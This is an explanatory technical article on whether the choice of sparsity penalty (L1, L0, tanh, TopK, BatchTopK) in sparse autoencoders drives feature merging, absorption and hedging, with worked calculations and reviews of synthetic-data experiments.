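# Whether the choice of sparsity penalty changes feature merging and absorption in sparse autoencoders

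## Sparse autoencoders, planted features, merging and absorption

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the internal activations of a larger network, usually a language model, to split them into parts a person can interpret. An activation here is the list of numbers that the larger network computes at one layer for each token (a word or piece of a word). In Google's Gemma-2-2b the list has 2,304 entries, and a single entry seldom corresponds to a single concept. The autoencoder converts this list into another, usually longer list of mostly zeros. Ideally, each non-zero entry in the new list stands for one concept.

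In practice, an entry often doesn't represent a single concept. When two concepts tend to occur together, the autoencoder may give them a joint entry (merging), or the entry for the narrower concept may activate in place of the entry for the broader one (absorption). There are several ways to force entries to zero, and it is not obvious whether any of them keeps the concepts separate.

### Activations as sums of features

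Sparse autoencoders rely on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that each concept has a fixed direction in the space of activations. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) represents several concepts at once as a sum of their directions, each weighted by how strongly its concept is active. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) gives the example of the token "Canada", whose activation would be the sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C", "noun" and so on.

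A network can hold more such directions than its activations have dimensions if the directions are nearly at right angles. Elhage and colleagues call this superposition. Each active concept then looks like a faint activation of others, but this interference stays low when few concepts are active at a time.

A *feature* is one of these directions. In synthetic experiments, the experimenter plants features in the data, and the autoencoder is meant to recover them. A *latent* is one hidden unit of the autoencoder. Older papers use "feature" for both, which obscures whether latents match features.

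For an activation x, the autoencoder computes the latents' activations z and then a reconstruction x̂:

z = σ(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each latent has a row in the encoder matrix W_enc, which is the direction it uses to detect its input, and a column in the decoder matrix W_dec, which is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. The decoder columns together form the dictionary. b_enc and b_dec are constant offsets, and σ is a function that sets many latents to zero. Training minimises the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖², averaged over many inputs.

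Reconstruction error alone does not determine which features an autoencoder learns. An autoencoder with twice as many latents as input dimensions could reach zero error by copying the input, with one latent for the positive part of each coordinate and one for the negative part. Its dictionary would then contain only the coordinates. So the designer constrains activity with either a *penalty*, a term in the loss that increases with latent activity, or a *budget*, a fixed number of latents that may be active.

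*Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) explains why this helps, using a theorem from the older literature on dictionary learning. The theorem assumes that every input combines at most k dictionary directions, that no two different combinations of that size give the same sum, and that the data contain enough different combinations. Under these assumptions, any two dictionaries that reconstruct the data perfectly with at most k active latents are the same, apart from the order and scale of their columns. The third assumption needs the most attention, because features that nearly always fire together supply few different combinations.

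The usual measure of activity is *L0*, the average number of latents that fire per input. The *true L0* is the average number of planted features active per input. An autoencoder whose L0 is below the true L0 has to represent some inputs with fewer latents than there are active features.

### Planting features in synthetic data

Researchers don't know the true features of a language model, so they can't check a dictionary against them. Synthetic data with known features avoid this problem. Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* describes an early example, a toy dataset of activations built to test whether an autoencoder could find its features.

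*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) describes a general method for generating synthetic activations from random directions of length one, which can optionally be adjusted to be closer to orthogonal. Each feature i has a firing probability p_i. For every sample, the generator draws one number per feature from a standard normal distribution, and the feature fires if its number exceeds the threshold that gives probability p_i. The threshold is about 0.25 for p = 0.4 and about 1.64 for p = 0.05. Correlating the draws for two features correlates their firings without changing how often each fires. Each firing feature then gets a magnitude c_i from a normal distribution cut off at zero, but a parent-child rule sets a child's magnitude to zero whenever its parent is inactive. The synthetic activation is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by its magnitude (x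 = Σ c_i d_i), plus an optional constant.

Other papers use cruder methods to make features co-occur. Elhage and colleagues use a single random draw for a whole set of features, so either all of them are active or none are. In *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), the generator first picks a group, then picks which of its features are active.

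The kind of co-occurrence in an experiment matters a good deal. Windows and doors are positively correlated in photographs because each makes the other more likely, but each also appears alone. Harry Potter and French poetry are negatively correlated in text because each makes the other less likely. Dogs and animals form a strict hierarchy because every dog is an animal, but many animals are not dogs. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) uses one small set-up for all three, in which feature 1 fires on 25% of inputs and only the conditional probabilities of feature 2 change. The last two columns below are calculated from these settings.

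| Relation | Feature 2 fires, given feature 1 | Feature 2 fires, without feature 1 | Inputs with both | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive correlation | 20% | 10% | 5% | 3.1% |
| Negative correlation | 10% | 20% | 2.5% | 4.4% |
| Strict hierarchy | 20% | 0% | 5% | 1.3% |

Under either kind of correlation, all four combinations of the two features occur. In a hierarchy, only three occur, because the child never appears without the parent. An autoencoder therefore has no example of the child's direction without the parent's.

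Synthetic data of this kind make the autoencoder's task easier, because every input really is a sum of feature directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore describe their benchmark as a lower-bound test, meaning that a method that fails on it is unlikely to work on a language model. Success on the benchmark is a less reliable predictor, because nobody knows how many features a real model has or how strongly they correlate, and the experimenter has to guess both.

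### What goes wrong with "animal" and "dog"

In the table's hierarchy, "animal" is present on 25% of inputs and "dog" on 5%, their directions are at right angles, and every magnitude is one. An autoencoder that recovers both features has one latent for each. A cat activates the animal latent, and a dog activates both.

*Merging* means that a latent's decoder direction contains components of two or more features. The definition depends only on the decoder, not on the cause of the merging. *Absorption* and *hedging* are narrower terms for two ways it happens.

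| Outcome | Decoder directions | On a cat | On a dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both features recovered | "animal"; "dog" | animal latent fires | both latents fire |
| Even merging | one latent with "animal" and "dog" in equal parts | it fires at half strength | it fires at full strength |
| Absorption | "animal"; "animal" plus "dog" | animal latent fires | only the dog latent fires |
| Hedging | a single latent, mostly "animal" with some "dog" | it fires | it fires somewhat more strongly |

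In absorption, the latent for a general feature (the parent) stays off when a more specific feature (the child) is present, and the child's latent carries the parent's direction. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) shows how the weights produce this. If the parent is "animal" and the child is "dog", the encoder direction of the animal latent becomes "animal" minus "dog". That latent gives 1 on a cat and 0 on a dog, where the two parts cancel. On a dog, the dog latent gives 1 and adds "animal" plus "dog" to the output, so the reconstruction is still exact but uses one active latent instead of two. The absorbed solution in this example has an L0 of 0.25, compared with 0.30 for the true features, so a preference for few active latents favours the wrong dictionary.

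The same paper documents absorption in a real model. One latent in an autoencoder trained on Gemma-2-2b appears to detect words that start with S, but it does not fire on "short". A latent for the word "short" fires instead and also encodes the starting letter. A user who labelled the first latent from the examples that activate it most strongly would not notice that it misses "short".

Absorption can also be partial. When the parent's magnitude varied in a toy model with four features, the parent's latent no longer turned off completely when the child was present. It fired at 0.22 when both features were at 1.00. A weaker form of absorption remained even when the child fired without its parent 5% of the time, with the parent's latent firing at 0.67 when both features were present. A strict hierarchy therefore produces the clearest cases but is not quite a necessary condition for absorption,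 although *Feature Hedging* lists it as one.

Hedging is merging that arises because the autoencoder has fewer latents than there are features. Suppose the autoencoder has a single latent for "animal" and "dog". Training mixes some "dog" into this latent, which should ideally represent only "animal", because doing so lowers the reconstruction error. To calculate by how much, assume there are no offsets and the weights are *tied*, meaning that the latent detects and reconstructs with the same direction. A latent that points exactly along "animal" misses the dog component on 5% of inputs, for an average squared error of 0.050. Tilting it towards "dog" makes the reconstruction of cats slightly worse and that of dogs much better. The best direction has about 0.24 parts "dog" to one part "animal", which reduces the error to 0.038. Chanin and colleagues trained a one-latent autoencoder on the same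 data and found a ratio of about a quarter in both the encoder and the decoder.

That calculation includes no sparsity penalty, so the reconstruction error alone produces the mixture. Raising an L1 penalty, which grows with the size of activations, did not remove the mixture in the experiment, because adding some "dog" to a latent that already fires on every animal does not make it fire more often. With negatively correlated features, the latent took on a negative component of the second feature, and a stronger penalty again made no difference. With positively correlated features, a high enough penalty did give the correct direction, provided the correlation was weak enough.

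Chanin and colleagues also report that hedging gets worse when the autoencoder has fewer latents, while absorption gets worse when it has more. When they gave the autoencoder a second latent, it recovered both the positively and the negatively correlated pair. When the features form a strict hierarchy, a second latent allows absorption instead.

### How researchers detect each failure

The most direct check compares each decoder direction with each planted feature by *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. An even mixture of "animal" and "dog" scores 0.71 with both. The absorbed dog latent has the same two scores, so the decoder alone is not enough to distinguish absorption from other merging. The hedged latent scores 0.97 with "animal" and 0.23 with "dog". A negative score means that the latent subtracts the feature, which is what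 hedging produces when features tend not to occur together.

A large dictionary needs a single number. The *mean correlation coefficient* (MCC), as Song and colleagues define it, pairs latents with features one to one so as to make the total similarity as high as possible, and then averages the absolute cosine similarity over the pairs:

MCC = (1/n) Σ |cos(latent, matched feature)|, where n is the smaller of the number of latents and the number of features.

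In their test, they planted 16 features in 8 dimensions and drew three at random for each sample. A TopK autoencoder, which lets a fixed number of latents fire per input, reached an MCC of 0.97, and a standard one reached 0.63. The gap between these two ways of enforcing sparsity is large, but the planted features had no tendency to fire together, so the result is little evidence about merging when features are correlated.

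MCC also misses some errors. The absorbed dictionary for "animal" and "dog" scores 0.85, since one latent matches its feature perfectly and the other scores 0.71. The hedged autoencoder scores 0.97 even though it has no latent for "dog", because MCC averages over the number of latents or features, whichever is smaller. It also uses absolute values, which discards the sign of each match.

Measuring when latents fire fills some of these gaps. *SynthSAEBench* treats each latent as a detector for the feature it matches best. *Precision* is the share of the latent's firings on which the feature is present, and *recall* is the share of the feature's appearances on which the latent fires. The absorbed animal latent has perfect precision but a recall of 0.8, because it misses the dogs, which make up a fifth of the animals. The hedged latent has perfect precision and recall as a detector of animals,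 so the hedging shows only in its decoder. If the two features were merely correlated, a hedged latent could also fire on inputs that contain feature 2 alone. If it fired on all of them, its precision in the positive case of the first table would fall to 0.77.

However, low recall does not prove absorption. In autoencoders trained on Gemma-2-2b, Chanin and colleagues found that a low L0 tends to go with high precision and low recall, and a high L0 with low precision and high recall. Diagnosing absorption requires showing both that the parent's latent does not fire and that the decoder of the latent that fires instead contains the parent's direction.

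### Four possible causes

Merging and absorption both lower the training loss, but researchers disagree about why, and the choice of penalty matters only under some explanations. One possible cause is *shrinkage*. An L1 penalty grows with the size of each activation, which makes activations systematically too small, and the autoencoder may combine features to reduce the resulting loss. If so, methods that don't penalize activation size should keep features separate. Another possible cause is the pressure for sparsity itself. Representing a dog with one latent instead of several lowers any penalty on activity and leaves more latents available under any fixed limit, so under this explanation no activation function would prevent merging or absorption.

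How often features appear could also affect whether they merge. A rare pair contributes little to the average error, and its members may appear apart too rarely for training to separate them. The same penalty would then merge some pairs and recover others as separate features. If features merge because the dictionary has too few latents, they should separate as it grows, whichever penalty is used.

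## What each sparsity penalty charges for features that fire together

If the pressure for sparsity causes merging, then two features that fire together must cost more through two latents than through one combined latent. Whether they do can be calculated from the formula of each method. With a penalty, the training loss for an input x is

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ φ(z_i)

where z_i is the activation of latent i, φ is the charge for one latent, and λ sets the strength of the penalty relative to the reconstruction error. The L1, L0 and tanh penalties differ only in φ. Methods with a budget drop the second term and limit the number of non-zero activations instead.

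### Three charges and two budgets

The *L1* penalty on a latent equals its activation, φ(z) = z, since activations are never negative. Its slope is the same everywhere, so it pushes strong activations towards zero as hard as weak ones, which causes shrinkage. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) describes how the L1 penalty can also fall without any gain in sparsity. Doubling the length of a decoder column and halving the latent's activation halves the penalty but leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Training could therefore make the penalty arbitrarily small without turning off any latent. The usual remedy is to hold every decoder column at length one, and all the penalty values below assume this.

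The *L0* penalty on each latent is proportional to 1 if z > 0 and 0 otherwise, so the total is λ times the number of active latents. It doesn't depend on the size of the activations, so it causes no shrinkage. However, the function is flat on both sides of its jump, so it has no useful gradient for training. JumpReLU autoencoders get around this with a threshold θ for each latent. An activation above θ passes through unchanged, an activation below it becomes zero, and training adjusts θ with an approximate gradient. The user still can't choose the resulting L0 directly. To match L0 values of 16, 32 and 64 on the small language model GPT-2 Small, Bussmann and colleagues used penalty strengths of 0.004, 0.0018 and 0.0008.

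The *tanh* penalty is a smooth approximation to L0. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describe a version, (A/B) tanh(Bz), that has slope A near zero and levels off at A/B. A latent on the edge of firing gets the same push towards zero as under L1, while a strongly active latent gets almost none. The resulting autoencoders preserved more of the language model's performance at a given L0, but their latents were much harder to interpret. Many more latents fired frequently, some on over 10% of inputs. Changing A and B didn't solve the problem, and the team set the idea aside.

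The penalty returned in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), this time together with JumpReLU:

λ Σ tanh(c · z_i · ‖W_dec,i‖), with c = 4

Here ‖W_dec,i‖ is the length of the latent's decoder column. Including it prevents the SAE from lowering the penalty by shrinking activations and lengthening decoder columns, so the length doesn't have to be fixed during training. For a column of length one, the penalty is 0.38 at an activation of 0.1, 0.96 at 0.5 and 0.999 at 1, where it almost equals the L0 penalty. Its slope falls from 4 at zero to about 0.005 at 1. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use this penalty in their JumpReLU experiments. *Experiments with an alternative method to promote sparsity* uses another approximation to L0, z/(z + ε), which gets closer to L0 as ε gets smaller.

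*TopK* has no sparsity penalty. For each input, it keeps the k largest activations and sets the others to zero. *BatchTopK* instead keeps the n × k largest activations across a batch of n inputs, so an input with many features can use more than k latents and a simple input can use fewer. One autoencoder that Bussmann and colleagues trained used a single latent on some inputs and more than 80 on others.

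Whether a BatchTopK latent fires on an input depends on the other inputs in the batch, which would be inconvenient after training. Bussmann and colleagues therefore average the smallest positive activation that survives in each batch and use the result as a fixed threshold. The autoencoder then works like a JumpReLU autoencoder with one threshold for all latents. TopK and BatchTopK usually add a small auxiliary loss to revive latents that have stopped firing, but this loss doesn't penalize activity.

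### How activation functions correspond to penalties

These methods are more closely related than their formulas suggest. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, show that ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK are all *proximal operators*. Let u be the number that the encoder computes for a latent before it applies the activation function. The proximal operator of a charge φ returns the z that minimises

½(z − u)² + λφ(z)

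which is a compromise between staying close to u and paying a low charge. Zhu and colleagues restrict z to non-negative values and obtain one activation function for each kind of sparsity.

| Restriction or charge | Best z | Activation function |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | max(u − λ, 0) | ReLU, shifted by λ |
| L0 | u if u ≥ √(2λ), otherwise 0 | JumpReLU with threshold √(2λ) |
| At most k non-zero values | the k largest positive u, unchanged | TopK |

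The L1 row follows from setting the derivative z − u + λ to zero. For L0, the minimum is either at z = u, where the objective equals λ, or at z = 0, where it equals u²/2, so the value is kept once u exceeds √(2λ). With λ = 0.08, for example, L1 reduces a value of 1 to 0.92 and sets anything below 0.08 to zero. L0 leaves the 1 unchanged and sets anything below 0.4 to zero. The penalty in the last row is zero for up to k non-zero values and infinite for more.

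Zhu and colleagues extend this to a whole encoder by starting from the older problem of finding the best sparse code for an input when the dictionary is already known. A standard method alternates between moving the code in the direction that reduces the reconstruction error and applying the proximal operator. One round of this method, starting from z = 0 with a step size of 1, has the form of a sparse autoencoder's encoder. A single round is exact if the decoder directions are at right angles to one another, but it usually gives only an approximate answer. Zhu and colleagues therefore let the encoder learn its own weights and offsets instead of copying them from the dictionary. In an ordinary ReLU autoencoder, a learned offset replaces the shift by λ.

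The result explains why ReLU goes with L1 and why JumpReLU and TopK both go with L0. But it only covers the best code for a given dictionary. To find out whether training favors a dictionary with merged features, one has to compare the total loss of different dictionaries on the same data.

### Two dictionaries for the same pair of features

Suppose two features have orthogonal unit directions f1 and f2. Only f1 fires on 40% of inputs, both fire on 40%, and neither fires on 20%. Each has magnitude 1 when it fires. The true L0 is 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.2. Since f2 never fires without f1, the pair forms a strict hierarchy with f1 as the parent.

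Two different dictionaries reconstruct these data perfectly, each with two latents and no offsets.

| | Separate latents | Merged latents |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder directions | f1; f2 | f1; (f1 + f2)/√2 |
| Encoder directions | f1; f2 | f1 − f2; √2 f2 |
| Activations when f1 fires alone | 1; 0 | 1; 0 |
| Activations when both fire | 1; 1 | 0; √2 |

The merged dictionary is a case of absorption, like the "animal" and "dog" example. With a plain ReLU, it works only if the weights aren't tied, because otherwise both merged latents would fire whenever f1 did.

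The reconstruction error is zero either way, so which dictionary has the lower loss depends only on the sparsity penalty. With separate latents, the average L1 penalty is 0.8 for f1 and 0.4 for f2, or 1.2 in total. The average L0 penalty is also 1.2 because every activation is 1. With merged latents, an input with both features has an L1 penalty of √2 ≈ 1.41 instead of 2, since the diagonal of a square is shorter than two of its sides combined. Its L0 penalty is 1 instead of 2.

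| Charge φ(z) | Separate latents | Merged latents | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1: z | 1.20 | 0.97 | 20% |
| √z | 1.20 | 0.88 | 27% |
| z/(z + 0.1) | 1.09 | 0.74 | 32% |
| tanh(4z) | 1.20 | 0.80 | 33% |
| L0 | 1.20 | 0.80 | 33% |

The merged dictionary has the lower value under every penalty in the table. For L1 and L0, no other dictionary that reconstructs the data exactly can have a lower one. Under L1, the activations for an input must add up to at least the input's length, because a chain of steps can't be shorter than the straight line between its ends. The merged dictionary reaches this minimum on every input because it has a latent in the same direction as each one. Under L0, every non-zero input needs at least one active latent, and the merged dictionary never uses more than one.

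Merging also reduces the penalty more under L0 and tanh than under L1. These two penalties put little or no pressure on the size of strong activations, so the incentive to merge in this example can't come from shrinkage.

### Why any concave charge favours merging

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) uses three colours and three shapes to illustrate the idea that sparsity favours combined latents. A small autoencoder might have six latents, one for each colour and each shape, and would need two to represent a blue square. A larger one could have nine latents, one for each combination, and would need only one. The paper cites earlier work that predicted this effect even for independent features.

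The claim can be made exact for two features. The argument below is derived from the definitions and is not a published finding. Let φ be any penalty that is zero at zero, positive for any positive activation, never decreasing, and concave. Concave means that each increase in activation adds no more to the penalty than the equal increase before it. Suppose two features at right angles fire together with magnitudes a and b. Separate latents incur a total penalty of φ(a) + φ(b). A single latent that points exactly along the combination fires at r = √(a² + b²) and incurs a penalty of φ(r).

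First, r is smaller than a + b, because (a + b)² = a² + b² + 2ab. Since φ never decreases,

φ(r) ≤ φ(a + b).

Next, draw a straight line from the origin to the point on the graph at a + b. Because φ is concave, its values at a and b lie on or above this line:

φ(a) ≥ a/(a + b) · φ(a + b)

φ(b) ≥ b/(a + b) · φ(a + b)

Adding these gives φ(a) + φ(b) ≥ φ(a + b), and therefore φ(a) + φ(b) ≥ φ(r).

The combined latent has a strictly smaller penalty. The two penalties could be equal only if φ were a straight line from zero to a + b and also flat between r and a + b, which is impossible if φ is positive for positive activations.

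L1, L0, tanh, z/(z + ε) and the Lp penalty φ(z) = z^p with 0 < p ≤ 1 all meet the conditions. (L0 counts as concave despite its jump, because the jump is upward and at zero.) Each of them penalizes one combined activation less than two separate ones, for any magnitudes a and b.

The squared penalty φ(z) = z², which isn't concave, removes the incentive to merge, because r² = a² + b² and the total penalty is the same for separate latents as for a merged one. But its slope at zero is zero, so it puts almost no pressure on weak activations and doesn't turn latents off. A penalty that pushes weak activations all the way to zero needs either a positive slope at zero or a jump there. With slope s, the total penalty for two weak features of equal magnitude a is about 2sa if they are separate and about 1.41sa if they are merged. With a jump, the total includes the jump twice if they are separate and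 once if they are merged. So the property that makes a penalty produce zeros also makes it favour merging, at least for weak features.

### When merging has a price

The argument works only if a suitable combined latent is available and using it doesn't harm the reconstruction. Both conditions hold in the 0.4/0.4/0.2 example, because f2 never appears without f1 and the two always have the same magnitude.

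Suppose instead that f2 fires alone on 5% of inputs, which were previously empty. The merged dictionary can no longer reconstruct every input, because neither of its latents points along f2. Under L1, the loss is lowest when the decoder direction for f2 tilts slightly towards f1, becoming proportional to f2 + εf1. When both features fire, the latent for f1 then has to supply only 1 − ε, which reduces the L1 norm by about ε. When f2 fires alone, the output contains an unwanted εf1, which adds ε² to the squared error. For small ε, the reduction in the penalty outweighs the added error because the first is proportional to ε and the second to ε². Minimising the total loss gives ε ≈ 0.4λ/(2 × 0.05) = 4λ, so a penalty strength of 0.01 produces a tilt of about 0.04. The tilt shrinks with λ but disappears only at λ = 0. The partial absorption in *A is for Absorption* has the same form.

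Under L0, by contrast, a slight tilt doesn't reduce the penalty, because the latent for f1 still fires and still adds 1. The penalty falls only if that latent switches off entirely, and then the reconstruction of f2 alone is poor. With these probabilities, the switch lowers the total loss only if λ is above about 0.06. Below that value, the total loss is lower with separate latents, even though the L0 penalty itself is still lower with merged ones.

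Adding a third latent changes this, because f1, f2 and their combination can then each have their own. Every input again needs only one active latent, and the reconstruction is exact. Any positive L0 penalty then favours the combination, as in the example of colours and shapes. Merging now requires an extra latent, which a wide autoencoder can easily spare.

Leask and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2 Small. When they replaced groups of latents in smaller autoencoders with similar latents from larger ones, L0 fell in almost every case. They also trained a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of the first, and it split a latent for "Einstein" into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". A penalty on activity would produce this pattern, although "Einstein" could also be a feature of GPT-2 in its own right.

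The fixed ratio of magnitudes matters just as much. Suppose f1 fires at 1 and f2 at only 0.5. The merged latents still reconstruct the input, but both now have to fire, the one for f1 at 0.5 and the combined one at 0.71. The L1 penalty is 1.21, compared with 1.5 for separate latents, so L1 still favours merging. The L0 penalty is 2 in both cases. If f2 fires more strongly than f1, the merged dictionary can't reconstruct the input exactly, because its latent for f1 can't take a negative value. A single latent can reconstruct both features exactly only when the ratio of their magnitudes matches the latent's direction. When magnitudes vary independently, as they may in real activations, an L0 penalty gives a much weaker incentive to merge than the example suggests.

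### Where a penalty and a budget differ

In the original example, an L0 penalty gives a loss of 1.2λ with separate latents and 0.8λ with merged ones. Reducing λ shrinks this difference but doesn't reverse it. Reducing λ doesn't reverse the difference under L1 either, even if the activations shrink to whatever size gives the lowest loss. The merged dictionary's loss is then lower by 0.234λ − 0.1λ², which is positive for every positive λ up to 2, the strength at which L1 reduces to zero a latent that would otherwise fire at 1. Any positive λ rewards extra sparsity, and setting λ to 0 removes the penalty that keeps the latents sparse.

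TopK instead caps the number of active latents. With k = 2, both dictionaries reconstruct every input exactly and have zero loss, so using one latent instead of two does not lower the loss.

With k = 1, only one latent can be active, so separate latents miss one feature whenever both fire, and the average squared error is 0.4. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso work through this case with the same probabilities and tied weights. They keep one latent on f2 and change the other to a mix of 0.6 parts f1 and 0.4 parts f2, which reduces the error to 0.154. The merged dictionary from the example has zero error, even with tied weights, because the latent with the larger activation is always the right one. When k is too small, the reconstruction error therefore favours merging even without a penalty on activity.

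The number of latents that must be allowed per input, k, depends on the method. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that, for a TopK autoencoder with tied weights and orthogonal features, giving each feature its own latent is not even a local minimum of the error if some inputs have more than k active features. TopK therefore needs k to be at least the largest number of features active on any input, which is 2 in the example. BatchTopK can use more latents on some inputs and fewer on others, so its k only needs to be about the average number of active features, 1.2.

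If five features fire independently, each on 40% of inputs, the true L0 is 2, but about 32% of inputs contain three or more features. A TopK budget of 2 would leave out at least one feature on each of those inputs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used BatchTopK on five features that fired at the same rate but were correlated, and recovered all five with a budget of 2. They got the same result with 50 correlated features and a budget equal to the true L0 of 11.

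A sufficient budget removes the reward for merging but doesn't guarantee separate latents. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiments, correlated features also appeared without each other, so merged latents would have increased the error. In a strict hierarchy, merging need not increase the error, and the two dictionaries in the example are tied at k = 2. The theorem that Song and colleagues rely on doesn't resolve this tie, because data in which f2 never appears without f1 contain too few different combinations of features. Which dictionary training finds then depends on its starting point and on the design of the autoencoder. Tied weights, for instance, would favour separate latents, because with k = 2 both merged latents would fire on every input that contains f1, giving an average error of 0.6.

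Tests on language models show little difference between the two approaches so far. Zhu and colleagues measured absorption with a first-letter test in four language models, at two layers each. The scores for TopK and JumpReLU never differed by more than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, and JumpReLU had slightly less absorption in six of the eight comparisons. One might have expected TopK to have less absorption if its budgets had been large enough. But nobody knows how many features are active in these models, so it is unclear whether budgets such as 230 latents for Gemma-2-2b were sufficient.

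## Merged feature pairs under an L1 penalty

The example of f1 and f2 shows that an L1 penalty can favor a merged dictionary, but not that training will produce one. Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?*, conjectured that autoencoders do learn common combinations of features instead of the features themselves. Three weeks later, Evan Anders and three colleagues published a test on planted features in which autoencoders learned combinations, though it is less clear how much of this was due to the L1 penalty.

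### Till's conjecture

Till imagines three features and an autoencoder with three latents. Features 1 and 2 are common and often fire together in a roughly fixed proportion, while feature 3 is rare. Ideally, each feature gets its own latent. With an L1 penalty, the autoencoder may instead learn one latent for feature 1 alone, one for feature 2 alone and one for the two together, which leaves none for feature 3.

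This lowers the L1 penalty only if the first two latents stay off when both features are present. A commenter gave encoder directions that achieve this. If features 1 and 2 lie along the two axes, exactly one latent fires on each input when the directions are (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (1, 1), with an offset of −1 for the third.

The merged dictionary has a lower average loss if feature 3 is rare enough. As an illustration (the numbers are not Till's), suppose λ is 0.1, every magnitude is 1, and features 1 and 2 fire together on 20% of inputs. The combined latent then lowers the average loss by about 0.011. If feature 3 has no latent, each input that contains it alone adds about 0.90 to the loss. The autoencoder therefore has a lower average loss without a latent for feature 3 if that feature fires on fewer than about 1.2% of inputs. Under an L0 penalty with the same λ, the limit is about 2.2%,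 so the argument isn't specific to L1.

Till doubted that tuning would help. A weaker penalty might recover feature 3 but reduce the sparsity the penalty is meant to produce. A fourth latent would cover feature 3 if features 1 and 2 always occurred in the same proportion, but if the proportion varied, it might represent a second mixture of features 1 and 2 instead.

The conjecture could also explain an earlier result from Anthropic. An autoencoder with 512 latents had one for the word "the" in mathematical prose, while one with 16,384 latents had one for "the" in complex analysis and another for "the" in topology and abstract algebra. Anthropic suggested that the true features might be even more specific. Till suggested that the model has one feature for "the" and others for the topics, and that wider autoencoders have room for more combinations of these features. Under both explanations,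 latents become more specific as the autoencoder gets wider, so distinguishing between them requires planted features.

### Two sets of two features

*Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (Anders, Neo and colleagues, 2024) uses synthetic data with two sets of two features, x1 and x2 in one and y1 and y2 in the other, which can be thought of as two colours and two shapes. In the basic design, every input contains exactly one feature from each set, so features in the same set never occur together. Each of the four possible pairs has a probability of 0.25, so features from different sets are independent.

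Anders and colleagues first trained a small model to compress the four features into two numbers and then reconstruct them. They trained the autoencoder on those two numbers rather than on the features themselves. The small model stored x1 and x2 in opposite directions along one axis, and y1 and y2 in opposite directions along a perpendicular axis. If x1 points right and y1 points up, an input with both lies somewhere in the upper right quarter of the plane, and a latent that merges them evenly points along the diagonal.

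The loss was the squared reconstruction error, divided by the squared length of the input, plus an L1 penalty. Anders and colleagues held the decoder columns at length one and tried five learning rates, from 0.00003 to 0.003, and five values of λ, from 0.01 to 1. They trained each autoencoder on 128 million samples.

In the first dataset, both features of a pair had the same magnitude, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Anders and colleagues trained five autoencoders from different random starts, with a learning rate of 0.0003 and λ = 0.3. All five learned combinations of features, and only one autoencoder had any latent for an individual planted feature. Changing the learning rate or λ didn't solve the problem.

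In the second dataset, the two magnitudes were independent, so a pair no longer had one fixed direction. They expected this to make the combinations less attractive, but the autoencoders learned the diagonals even more cleanly at almost every setting. Some runs with a high learning rate and a low λ did recover the planted features. Other runs with the same settings reached a lower loss with merged latents, so the runs that recovered the features had not minimized the training loss.

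In a third dataset, 75% of inputs contained only one feature, so each feature appeared alone with probability 18.75% and each pair appeared with probability 6.25%. More autoencoders recovered the planted features, but many still didn't, even with independent magnitudes. Neither the learning rate nor λ consistently affected which ones succeeded.

### Are the planted features the right answer?

One commenter objected that the autoencoder is not given the axes the experimenter chose. The same points in the plane could have come from features along other axes, so four perpendicular latents at a different angle might be just as good a solution.

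Another commenter thought the problem was worse. In the first dataset, both magnitudes are equal, so every point lies on a diagonal, and a single latent along that diagonal has a lower L1 penalty than two separate latents, as with f1 and f2. The commenter considered the diagonals the natural features of the data, so the autoencoder had learned the right features. Anders agreed about the first dataset, replying that its actual features were not the ones he had intended. He wished he had gone straight to the second dataset, and he no longer thought that two sets of mutually exclusive features were the best way to study the problem.

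The second commenter extended the criticism to independent magnitudes, arguing that the diagonals are the data's principal components (the directions of greatest variance). That isn't quite right, because the variance is the same in every direction in both datasets. The diagonals stand out in the second dataset because the points fill a square whose corners lie on them.

The square also weakens the first objection. Its sides are parallel to the planted axes, the only axes along which the two coordinates are independent. The second dataset therefore contains information about which features were planted, although an L1 penalty doesn't reward independence.

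There was also some disagreement about how much the rotation matters. Adding and subtracting the diagonal directions can recover all four planted ones, so nothing is lost in the way Till feared for feature 3. Anders doubted that this would work in a language model. For example, it isn't obvious how to recover a feature for "the" from three latents for "the" in different contexts.

### What L1 and L0 charge for the same data

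The values below for each dictionary's average penalty are calculated from the experiment's settings and do not come from the post. They assume that the planted directions have length one and that the reconstruction is exact.

| Dataset | L1, planted features | L1, diagonals | L0, planted features | L0, diagonals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs only, equal magnitudes | 1.00 | 0.71 | 2 | 1 |
| Pairs only, independent magnitudes | 1.00 | 0.94 | 2 | 2 |
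| 75% single features, independent magnitudes | 0.63 | 0.77 | 1.25 | 2 |

Both penalties favour the diagonals when the two magnitudes are equal, as they do for any pair with a fixed ratio. In the second row, the magnitudes a and b are independent and uniform. The planted features have activations a and b, which add up to 1 on average. The diagonal latent between them has activation (a + b)/√2, and one of its neighbours supplies the rest with activation |a − b|/√2. These two activations add up to √2 times the larger magnitude. The larger magnitude averages 2/3, so the total averages 0.94, compared with 1 for the planted features.

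L1 therefore favours the diagonals by about 6%, while L0 favours neither dictionary, because two latents fire on practically every input with either one. Training with L0 could end at any angle, not necessarily at the planted features. Merging lowers the L1 penalty here only because L1 depends on the size of the activations. That dependence also causes shrinkage, so merging and shrinkage have a common source in this dataset, though neither causes the other. Anders and colleagues only used L1, so the L0 columns are predictions.

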